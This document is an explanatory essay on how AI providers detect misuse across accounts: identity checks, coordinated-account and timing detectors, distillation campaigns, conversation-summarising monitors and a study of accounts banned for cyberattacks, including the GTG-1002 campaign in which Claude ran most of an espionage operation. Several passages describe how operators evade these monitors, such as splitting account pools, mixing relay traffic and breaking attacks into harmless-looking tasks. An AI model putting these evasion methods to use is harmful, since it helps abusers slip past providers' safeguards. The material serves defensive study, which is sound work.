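An identity check tries to tie an account to something scarcer than an email address or a phone number. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for it selectively. In April 2026, Business Today (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the checks applied to "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse, while the company's help page also mentions routine checks and access to certain capabilities. OpenAI's main rules are in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* adds that any user may occasionally have to prove eligibility, without exceptions. As of late 2026, the rules compare as follows:

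| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main occasions | Signs of abuse, routine checks, certain capabilities | Access to certain products, features, models or programs |
| Proof for a person | Physical government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Physical government photo ID, sometimes a selfie |
| Proof for a business | Legal name, address and registration number, plus a person's ID | Details matching official records, and documents if requested; some programs also require a person's ID |
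| Verifications per person | No published limit | One account or organisation |
| After a failure | Further attempts and a help form, but Anthropic bans suspect accounts that don't pass | No manual override, but existing access continues |

OpenAI has tightened its limit on how many organisations one ID can verify. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that the limit was one every 90 days when OpenAI introduced the check in April 2025. At that rate, one person could have verified about four a year.

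The limit matters more to a large operator than the check. A pool the size of Moonshot's would need 5,380 people with documents OpenAI accepts. If each charged $50 for the use of their identity (an invented figure), the pool would cost $269,000, compared with about $215 at the old Twitter price. But the operator pays this only for accounts that need verification, and someone content with the models available to unverified accounts may never face the check.

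Asking late can also be more effective than asking at sign-up, because the person who registered an account often isn't the one using it. Thomas and colleagues noticed this on Twitter, where only 47% of the accounts they bought came with the password to the linked email address. Asking users to confirm the address again would have locked many buyers out. In the Google study, sellers typically kept control of a phone number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for about a month. Anthropic's demand for ID after it sees signs of resale should work similarly, because the reseller has to find someone whose face matches the document, possibly long after buying the account.

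There is good evidence that criminals get past identity checks at companies outside AI. A Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report automated the creation of accounts at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity check, and stored the verified accounts for later. The same group used fake verification pages that passed a victim's details to the real service. The victim completed a genuine check, and the group took over the resulting session. Requiring a live selfie doesn't prevent this, because the face and the document are both real. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has beaten its own checks this way, but it has no reason to expect AI companies to be exempt. Someone who steals an API key doesn't need to pass a check if the key's owner already has.

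Regional restrictions are easier to get around. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, Russia or Iran, and the influence operations in its report got past such limits with VPNs, foreign phone numbers and third-party services. The restrictions do make access somewhat harder, and they force operators to use intermediaries that a provider can learn to recognise. But they also give ordinary people in those countries a reason to use the same intermediaries, so a student in Shanghai who wants help with an essay produces much the same network signals as a distillation campaign. Using an intermediary is therefore still good evidence that someone is breaking the regional rules, but weaker evidence of anything worse.

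Identity checks also burden some honest users more than others. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes complaints from Russian passport holders who lost their Claude accounts after verifying, including a paying subscriber who lived legally in New Zealand, where Anthropic sells access. Nobody has established that nationality caused the bans, and Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Russian citizens. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complained of still having no access to advanced models after passing the ID check. These are individual complaints, but they show why a failed check harms a legitimate user, who may have only one identity to offer, more than a professional abuser who loses one account out of many. Handing over a passport and a face scan is also a real loss of privacy, even when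 the check goes smoothly.

Anthropic's enforcement figures suggest that mistaken bans may be increasing. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users appealed about 3.5% of the bans, roughly the same share as before, but Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the appealed bans, up from 3.3%. The totals don't show whether reviewers became more lenient or the bans became less accurate.

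Abusers also appeal their suspensions. After the Twitter purge, only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged that 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts.

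## Links and timing across many accounts

An operator with thousands of accounts can make each one look like an ordinary customer, but it costs more to make them all look unrelated. Unrelated customers pay with their own cards, connect from their own homes and offices, and keep their own hours. An operator saves money by sharing cards and proxies across accounts, which links them. An operator with 5,000 accounts on 50 cards would need another 4,950 cards to remove the payment links. Running all the accounts with one program also tends to give them matching schedules and near-identical requests.

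Some of these links are easy to remove, as Alibaba's operators showed by using virtual cards. Others come from the work the accounts do, and social networks have the longest public record of using these to detect misuse.

### Accounts that act together

Facebook's SynchroTrap looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) suggests an economic reason for this pattern. Attackers rent machines by the hour or use hacked ones that may go offline at any time, so they run many accounts from a few machines within a limited time. Their customers also tend to order a fixed number of likes or followers by a deadline. In one case, 450 accounts advertising diet pills spent a week uploading photos from a small set of IP addresses.

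The system records each action as a user, a time and a "constraint", which is something the attacker has to reuse. The constraint is the IP address for logins and photo uploads, and the page or person the attacker is promoting for likes and follows. Two users' actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

Next, the system compares pairs of accounts over a longer period, such as a week, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

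similarity = matches / (actions by A + actions by B − matches)

If one account has 40 events, another has 50, and 30 of them match, the similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. Subtracting the matches avoids counting them twice.

The system then discards every pair below a threshold, which Facebook keeps secret, and treats the remaining pairs as links in a network. A cluster is a set of accounts joined by a chain of links. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C never acted at the same time. This helps the system follow a campaign whose accounts work in shifts, but a single false link can join an innocent group to a guilty one. Facebook therefore ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. In larger clusters, it cancelled only the actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster.

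Comparing only accounts that share a constraint saves computing time and prevents false links. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one in a billion pairs of unrelated accounts looked similar, comparing every pair would create about 500 false links.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed at least 99% as malicious in each of the five activities SynchroTrap monitored. Facebook's existing detectors for likes, follows and logins had missed about 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap found in those activities.

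The data on adaptation cover a shorter period. Over the first 11 weeks, detections stayed fairly steady for three of the activities. For likes and follows, they fell after the first month, then levelled off at around 100,000 accounts a week. Cao and colleagues suspected that attackers had run short of accounts or paused to protect the ones they had. But detections would also have dropped if attackers had learned to spread out their actions.

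Spreading actions over more time delays the job, and spreading them over more addresses costs money. Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how many accounts can use one constraint without forming a cluster, but it is too high to matter. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the detection period, which is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts for a week of one-hour windows. The true maximum may be far lower, but Cao and colleagues describe finding it as an open mathematical problem.

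### Judging an account by its connections

SynchroTrap misses abusive accounts that don't act in step with others. Facebook later built a system that judges an account by the people, groups, devices and addresses connected to it. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes direct features, such as the number of friend requests an account has sent, from "deep" features, such as the average number its friends have sent. The system looks up to two steps away, for example at friends of friends. It summarises what it finds with averages, percentiles and measures of variety, which gives more than 20,000 features per account.

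The system is designed to exclude the account's own direct features. In an earlier spam experiment, the model relied so heavily on whether a user had posted a link that it flagged almost everyone who had. Spammers could also have avoided detection by putting the web address inside a photo.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks. It caught half of the abusive ones at a precision of 95%, which a model based on each account's own behaviour couldn't reach. The test set held equal numbers of abusive and legitimate accounts, so the results from live use are a better guide. Over a month of live use, precision never fell below 97%. Abusive accounts made up 3.8% of active accounts, compared with an estimated 5.2% without the system. That 27% reduction is large for a system that runs after all the others, but nearly three quarters of the abusive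 accounts remained.

Xu and colleagues argue that deep features are hard to manipulate because an attacker controls an account but not its neighbours. An attacker could connect fake accounts to one another, but a group with no outside friends looks suspicious. Connecting them to real people brings in data the attacker can't control, and trying this on a large scale produces many rejected friend requests.

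Before the launch, attackers sometimes adapted to Facebook's new detectors within hours. Xu and colleagues knew of no such reports in more than two years of use after the launch. Their measurements cover only one month, but are fairly convincing for that month because people labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day. If attackers had found a way around the system, the share of abusive accounts should have risen.

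The argument is weaker for a model provider. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system struggles with accounts that have few connections, and a customer of a model API has no friends list. The customer's account is linked instead to payment cards, addresses, devices and phone numbers. The operator chooses most of these but can't control who else has used them. A rented proxy, for example, may have carried traffic from many other accounts, and only the provider can see their history. If the provider has banned most of those accounts, any new account on the proxy is suspicious before it sends a request, even if its owner is honest.

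### What AI companies linked in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that together generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily generate.

| Developer | Exchanges | Signals Anthropic reported |
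|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing fitted its public product plans |

A shared payment method can link two accounts without showing who runs them, while metadata that leads to a named researcher can identify the organisation. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of several types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic still identified the company because details in the requests matched its staff.

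The requests also showed a pattern when Anthropic viewed the accounts together. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning, which is harmless on its own. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. MiniMax's traffic also moved as a group, with nearly half of it redirected to a new model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it. Honest customers try new models too, so a switch like this is more useful for confirming that accounts are linked than for finding linked accounts.

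None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month, according to Just Security. This somewhat supports Anthropic's account, though both companies compete with DeepSeek.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also from February, describes an extraction campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini model. The prompts tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in whatever language the user was writing. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, but it doesn't give the number of accounts or describe any links between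 them. The case is therefore evidence that a provider can detect extraction from the requests, but it provides little evidence about whether linking accounts would have helped.

Later in 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a China-linked espionage group was using publicly available software to pool accounts from several AI companies behind a single access point. Such software can hide individual users' traffic patterns from a provider. Google recommends that providers study the network infrastructure behind these pools. That infrastructure may be easier to recognise than the individual accounts, but some users of the same software will be hobbyists sharing a subscription.

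### Accounts that take turns

SynchroTrap's one-hour window would not work well on a busy model API. Two unrelated developers who each send hundreds of requests a day will almost always have requests within an hour of each other, so they would look synchronised if they happened to share a VPN address. Accounts in a pool can also be active at different times.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the software that decides which account sends each request. Suppose eight programs, called workers, share 40 accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends another, often from a different account. At most eight accounts can be busy at once, and the number stays close to eight because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another.

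Khilar measures this with a ratio:

R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of the accounts' individual variances

If each of the 40 accounts is busy 20% of the time, its individual variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances sum to 6.4. With 40 unrelated users, the number of busy accounts would also have a variance of about 6.4, so R would be about 1. That number would often range from five to eleven. With eight workers that never pause, it would always be eight, so R would be 0. Real workers pause between requests, which puts R between 0 and 1.

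The method works best when another detector has already found part of the campaign. Khilar inserted artificial pools into real traffic from 1,611 to 3,069 accounts and gave the method a fifth of each pool's accounts. For several kinds of pool, 20 minutes of timing data was enough to rank the remaining accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00. The AUC is the chance that a random account from the pool ranks above a random unrelated one. At 0.92, an account from the pool would still rank below an average of 240 out of 3,000 unrelated accounts, which leaves a lot of checking. The method also found two real relays in the traffic, with 46 and 56 accounts, though it found one of them only when Khilar searched the data again. It failed to find inserted rotating pools in that traffic when it had no known accounts to start from.

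Speed matters because accounts may not last long. Khilar cites Anthropic's figures from October 2026, which say that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. A system that needs a week of activity can't link such accounts by their schedules, though it could still link them by a payment card or proxy that stays in use after they are banned.

Adding random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide a pool that rotated through its accounts. Giving each worker its own account did hide the pool, and it did not reduce throughput when the provider's usage limits were loose. When limits were tight and the operator could run few requests at once, the operator kept only 55–61% of the original throughput. In the earlier model of when a change is worthwhile, that is a lost share r of about 40%, which recurs every day. A provider could therefore make this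 signal last longer by tightening the limits on new accounts, but this would also restrict honest new customers.

### Offices, classrooms and small groups

Some innocent groups of accounts share almost everything that accounts in a campaign share. Facebook found IP addresses with more than 100,000 daily users. Khilar's timing tests included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own keys, and its timing looked just like a campaign's. Khilar writes that timing shows that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

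Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested what a provider could learn from questions alone if an operator had removed every other link between its accounts. The study added campaigns of 50 accounts, each no busier than a typical user, to real conversations from WildChat. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with related questions caught the simplest campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none. Many older detectors examine accounts separately because, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* points out, they assume that one account carries out the whole extraction.

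The group monitor also raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when a few accounts were only running a standard maths test on the model, as any company choosing a supplier might. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems. Khilar concludes that a monitor can catch a campaign only when the campaign's accounts look more unusual as a group than any innocent group active in the same week. A provider that serves many schools and testing companies will therefore find campaigns harder to detect, even if the people running them change nothing.

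The campaigns also made up an unrealistically large share of the accounts the monitor examined, at 14–50%. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When campaigns made up 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. The results were much better when the provider already knew some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign, the method recovered 96–100% of it, although Khilar set the thresholds using the test data and told the method the campaign's size. Like the timing results, this suggests that a provider should use coordination mainly to extend a case it has already opened.

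Small operators can escape these methods without trying. Facebook's minimum of 200 accounts per cluster would have excluded both of the real relays that Khilar found, and a fraudster with one account has no others to coordinate. A large operator could escape by splitting its accounts into groups of fewer than 200. With 5,000 accounts, it would need at least 26 groups, each with its own cards, proxies and schedule. It would lose some of the savings from sharing, but 26 sets of infrastructure still cost much less than 5,000.

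### One account with many customers

A reseller relay creates a different problem, because one account carries many people's work. The relay account in Anthropic's September report served more than a dozen unrelated customers but could have been mistaken for a single biologist's account. Someone had used the account to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The account was new, had a randomly generated email address and connected through US servers that hid the user's location.

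Anthropic traced the logins to proxies shared with an account farm, a bulk supply of accounts that it had already banned. The ban removed the farm's accounts but not the proxies, which remained in use and linked the new account to the old ones. Anthropic would have missed this link if it had not kept a record of how the banned accounts connected.

The shared proxies were good evidence of resale, but they did not help identify the grant application that one customer had drafted with Claude in about an hour. Claude's biology classifiers did not block the work because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous. All the customers had the same account, proxies and login history, whatever they were using Claude for.

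Mixing customers also weakens methods that compare accounts. The timing of a relay's requests combines the habits of everyone using it, and its average request may resemble none of theirs. One proxy network in Anthropic's February disclosure ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests to make the distillation harder to detect. Khilar argues that if a campaign consists entirely of real users' requests, its questions may be statistically identical to ordinary traffic, and no monitor that sees only the questions could tell them apart.

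Banning a relay cuts off all its customers, including those who broke only the regional rules. But the person who wrote the grant application could buy access the same day from another relay that shares no account, card or proxy with the first. To recognise that customer again, a provider would have to separate the conversations inside each relay and compare the work people were doing.

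## Sequences of tasks and tool use

Users can disguise which account they are using more easily than what they are using a model for, but a single request seldom reveals that purpose. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who had Claude look up suppliers, write requests for quotes and prepare tender documents, as any purchasing department does. Together, the requests showed that the manager was buying goods with military uses for Russian customers through intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong. The manager also wrote briefings that described the scheme as a way around European trade controls.

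To detect a pattern like this, a provider has to turn a long record of exchanges into a short description of what the user is doing. It can summarise each exchange, combine the summaries for a session or an account, match the result to a list of known techniques, and score how serious the activity looks. A mistake in an early step carries into later ones.

### Summarising and grouping conversations

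*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) described how Anthropic does the summarising. The company had recently enabled Claude to operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button could come from a developer testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking interest in their ads.

Some misuse is apparent only across many actions, such as several thousand clicks on advertisements that would each look innocent alone. To detect it, a model first condenses each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit in a single prompt, so a model can then read one user's summaries together and report on the overall pattern. The report cites typical exchanges for a person to check. The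 model also assigns a level of harm, which helps determine whether anyone reviews the account.

This kind of monitoring should stay useful longer than a text filter, because an adversary who rewords every request but does the same job will still produce much the same summary. An adversary could still try to mislead the summariser, so Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret.

Human raters judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. The reports on whole accounts are harder to check because they contain more inference. Reviewers read the report first and opened the exchanges behind it only if they agreed that the activity looked suspicious. That procedure catches false alarms, but it would miss abuse that the report had left out. The system did flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives,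 even though its instructions hadn't listed that activity, so it can find some harms that nobody anticipated.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) provides an outside test of monitors on computer-use tasks. Their success rates were typically 65% to 85%, too low for a provider to rely on them alone. Hierarchical summarisation raised the rates, and helped the newer of two Claude models more.

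Anthropic's other published method, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), looks for patterns across many users. A model first describes each conversation's topic. The system then turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. A model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

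For general research, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts, to protect privacy. Anthropic's safety staff don't have that limit and can trace a cluster back to its accounts. They found one network of accounts that repeatedly asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but together they were a spam operation. Another network used one elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play, and several other accounts were reselling access to Claude. Simple string matching would have missed some of these cases because the wording or format varied.

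Clio can't find an isolated extreme case, because one conversation doesn't form a cluster. Anthropic also doesn't automatically ban the users in a cluster, because some of them may be innocent.

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Some users disguise a harmful project by breaking it into requests that look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors could recognise these requests. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on single questions, where guessing would give 0.5. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

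They then judged users instead of questions. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts and had a model read them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small one. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest, because a user can push old prompts out of a fixed window by sending enough ordinary ones.

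Mixing in ordinary requests still increased false positives for every detector tested. One likely reason is that a long history makes any user look worse, because the system keeps only the 30 most suspicious-looking prompts. If a toxicologist has sent 400 harmless prompts, those 30 are the most suspicious-looking 7.5%, and they could be alarming.

An attacker can also spread the pieces over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to detect this. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from any account. When the scores of the most suspicious requests in a group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Few requests need this second reading, so about 99% of traffic is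 hardly delayed.

The test hid simulated attacks, based on hacking exercises, in ordinary traffic. When harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations ten to one, the monitor caught 81–87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.4–3.1%, while a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75% at 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the two monitors caught 65.8% and 55% respectively, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. That rate means about 400 false alarms in 27,200 harmless conversations. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic, so most alarms there would be false.

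Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full view of its scores and clusters. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter an attack across neighbouring clusters, so the final version searches several clusters at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same trick under new user names. This makes it harder to adapt, because an attacker has to invent a new approach for each account. An attacker who works very hard at disguising the pieces can still hide some of them.

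A monitor may flag an attack too early or too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured this with about 6,200 artificial records of AI agents at work. They counted a monitor as successful only if its first flag fell between the first harmful step and the step that completed the attack. In one record, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

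Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated split-up attacks from harmless work well, and the best had AUCs of around 0.95. But their first flag fell within the harmful period in only 33–50% of attacks, even though they could flag up to 10% of harmless records. Most of the other flags came too early, on preparatory steps. In a further test where the agent refused the user's request at the first harmful step, most of the monitors still flagged 28–48% of the records.

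How much this matters depends on what the provider does with a flag. Blocking an agent during harmless preparation annoys users who would have done nothing wrong. If the flag only adds to an account's file, flagging early does little harm, and a refused request is still evidence of what the user wanted. These results are therefore a bigger problem for automatic blocking than for investigations of whole accounts.

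### What 832 banned accounts did

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied this approach to 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that numbers the methods used in cyberattacks. ATT&CK groups these techniques under tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data.

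The accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Most of the activity was preparation:

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
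| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts studied used Claude for it, but it was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. On a risk scale from 0 to 100, those 54 accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Several other techniques that attackers use once inside a network, such as stealing stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Malware development and evasion barely distinguished high-risk accounts from the rest, because almost everyone did them.

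Some traits that investigators have traditionally relied on were weak predictors of risk. The attacker's assessed skill and the number of techniques had correlations of 0.28 and 0.27 with the rest of the risk score, so each accounts for only about 7–8% of the variation in risk. About 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent, but accounts limited to the chat interface, the API or coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

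The weak result for the number of techniques may be partly due to analyzing each account separately. An attacker who divides an operation among five accounts would appear as five accounts that each use few techniques, and each might still score highly.

The study also included no innocent users, so its markers rank abusers by how serious they are but can't show how many honest security testers would have looked the same. Like any sample of caught users, it leaves out those who escaped detection.

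### How far the score builds in its own findings

The risk score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these factors so that an account stands out even when one is missing or unclear. Security risk formulas usually multiply their factors, which makes the total zero if any factor is zero.

The invented examples below, with each factor scored from 0 to 10, show the difference:

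| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who accidentally creates a self-spreading exploit | 0 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Criminal with working malware but no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Fraudster with moderate scores throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |

Multiplying puts the fraudster far ahead and ignores the other two. Adding gives all three about the same rank, which suits a team that wants to stop malware before anyone uses it. The total expresses how concerned Anthropic thinks a defender should be, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

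This makes the finding about lateral movement partly circular. Someone moving through a network has already broken into it, which should raise the impact part of the score. Guru and colleagues also write that lateral movement, password theft and web shells (hidden scripts that let an attacker control a website's server) carry "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that weight is part of the score, accounts that use these techniques automatically score higher. The gap is only about 10 points out of 100, so a modest automatic increase could produce most of it.

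They guarded against this problem when they tested skill by removing it from the score before calculating its correlation with the rest. Leaving skill out kept the top six accounts in the same order and changed the overall ranking very little. They report no such test for lateral movement. A better test would compare the marker with something outside the score, such as the number of victims that other investigators later confirmed.

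The finding is still plausible, because asking a model to act inside someone else's network is closer to causing harm than asking it to write a program that may never run. The study supports treating lateral movement as a reason to review an account sooner, but it doesn't measure how much more harm such accounts do.

### GTG-1002 and the shift to orchestration

The account with the highest possible score, 100, belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic made the case public in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself.

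GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. A provider that only counted techniques would have had no reason to investigate this group first.

GTG-1002 stood out for how it connected the techniques. The group linked Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so that Claude could run them and read the results. Claude then used those results to choose the next step, and went from scouting a target to breaking in, moving through the network and taking data. Many other attackers asked Claude for a program and ran it themselves. A list of techniques looks much the same in both cases because it doesn't show who made the decisions or how quickly one step followed another.

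Guru and colleagues mapped every observation to an existing ATT&CK category, but found no category for an AI agent that runs a whole attack or decides for itself where to go next. Anthropic is discussing additions to ATT&CK with MITRE and developing its own signals for such behaviour.

The operation also avoided detection by using software to split the work into small jobs for Claude that looked defensive, such as mapping a system or checking whether a password worked. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that Anthropic found the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, which their own monitor is meant to automate.

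An attacker may lose a lot by giving up orchestration. A group that went back to typing each command would look less automated, but it would also lose most of the speed and scale it gained from AI. In the earlier model of when a change is worthwhile, that loss corresponds to a large r.

Tool use can also leave traces that connect sessions. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them university students, who targeted roughly 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and some of the agents kept working while the operators were away. The operators saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each session could continue from the last. Whenever an agent loads one of these files into a prompt, the provider receives text that can link the new session to earlier ones. Deleting the files would remove that link, but the agents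 could then no longer pick up where the last session ended.

### When serious behaviour becomes ordinary

Behavioural markers lose value too, even when nobody is trying to evade them. In the Attack Navigator study, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts inside a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft by 6.2%. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The mix of techniques changed, but the median number stayed at 16.

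Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If investigators became better at recognising intrusions in progress, they would have banned more of the accounts responsible even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed. The study can't separate this effect from a real change in behaviour. But Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skill attackers using Claude in live operations, and they expect the techniques that now distinguish the most dangerous accounts to become standard.

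As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 abusive accounts are especially dangerous, and that a marker appears in 20% of those and 5% of the other 900. The marker selects 20 dangerous accounts and 45 others, so 31% of the accounts it selects are dangerous. If it later appears in 80% of the dangerous accounts and 60% of the rest, it selects 80 dangerous accounts and 540 others, and the share falls to 13%. The marker then finds four times as many dangerous accounts, but it's much less useful for deciding which accounts to review first.

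Orchestration also seems to be becoming less useful as a signal. In September 2026, ten months after disclosing GTG-1002, Anthropic reported that the group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the set-up. Honest developers also use agents that plan, delegate and run commands for hours, so a detector that looked only for autonomy would flag a large share of ordinary programming.

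If misuse and legitimate use involve the same sequences of tasks and tool calls, frequent retraining can't help a detector tell them apart. The provider also needs information beyond the behaviour itself, such as who owns the network that the agent is working in.

### Security testers and biologists

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Testers routinely scan networks, steal passwords and move from machine to machine, so their work also shows the strongest markers in the Attack Navigator study. Unlike an attacker, a tester has the owner's permission, but a provider usually can't see that permission.

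GTG-1002 exploited this by posing to Claude as a security firm doing defensive tests. The resulting suspicion also falls on honest users. When Tamkin and colleagues looked for mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers, they found that the classifiers had flagged several clusters of harmless programming questions about security or networking.

Better classifiers help with the clearer cases. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built keeps a memory of the session, so what the user said earlier affects how it scores later commands. In their data, purely defensive goals always counted as harmless, and goals such as releasing a self-spreading program always counted as harmful. Network scanning and penetration testing counted as harmful only if the purpose was malicious.

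A language model labelled each passage by answering a set of policy questions. If it was unsure and could have reached different answers, it left the passage unlabelled. This is a sensible way to avoid training on guesses, but it makes the results look better than they are, because the probe's 93.1% detection rate covers only passages the model could confidently label as harmful. It leaves out many passages where a tester and an intruder would be hardest to tell apart.

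Biology is harder still, because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's September report describes five cases but explicitly does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. One case began when a classifier blocked a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous but might also have helped people develop treatments. Anthropic investigated further partly because the research was to take place at a military institute, which is a fact about the institution rather than the user's behaviour.

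In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only the weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. A third case was the orthopoxvirus grant application written through the reseller relay.

The remaining two cases involved research on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports. That looks suspicious, but a scientist protecting unpublished work might ask for the same. Although the purpose of the research remained uncertain, Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for a clear violation,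 using Claude from a region where it doesn't sell access.

Even complete knowledge of a scientist's intentions might not reveal whether their work contributes to a weapons programme. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, but most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A model given all of these researchers' notes could have correctly classified their intentions as harmless.

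### Trusted access

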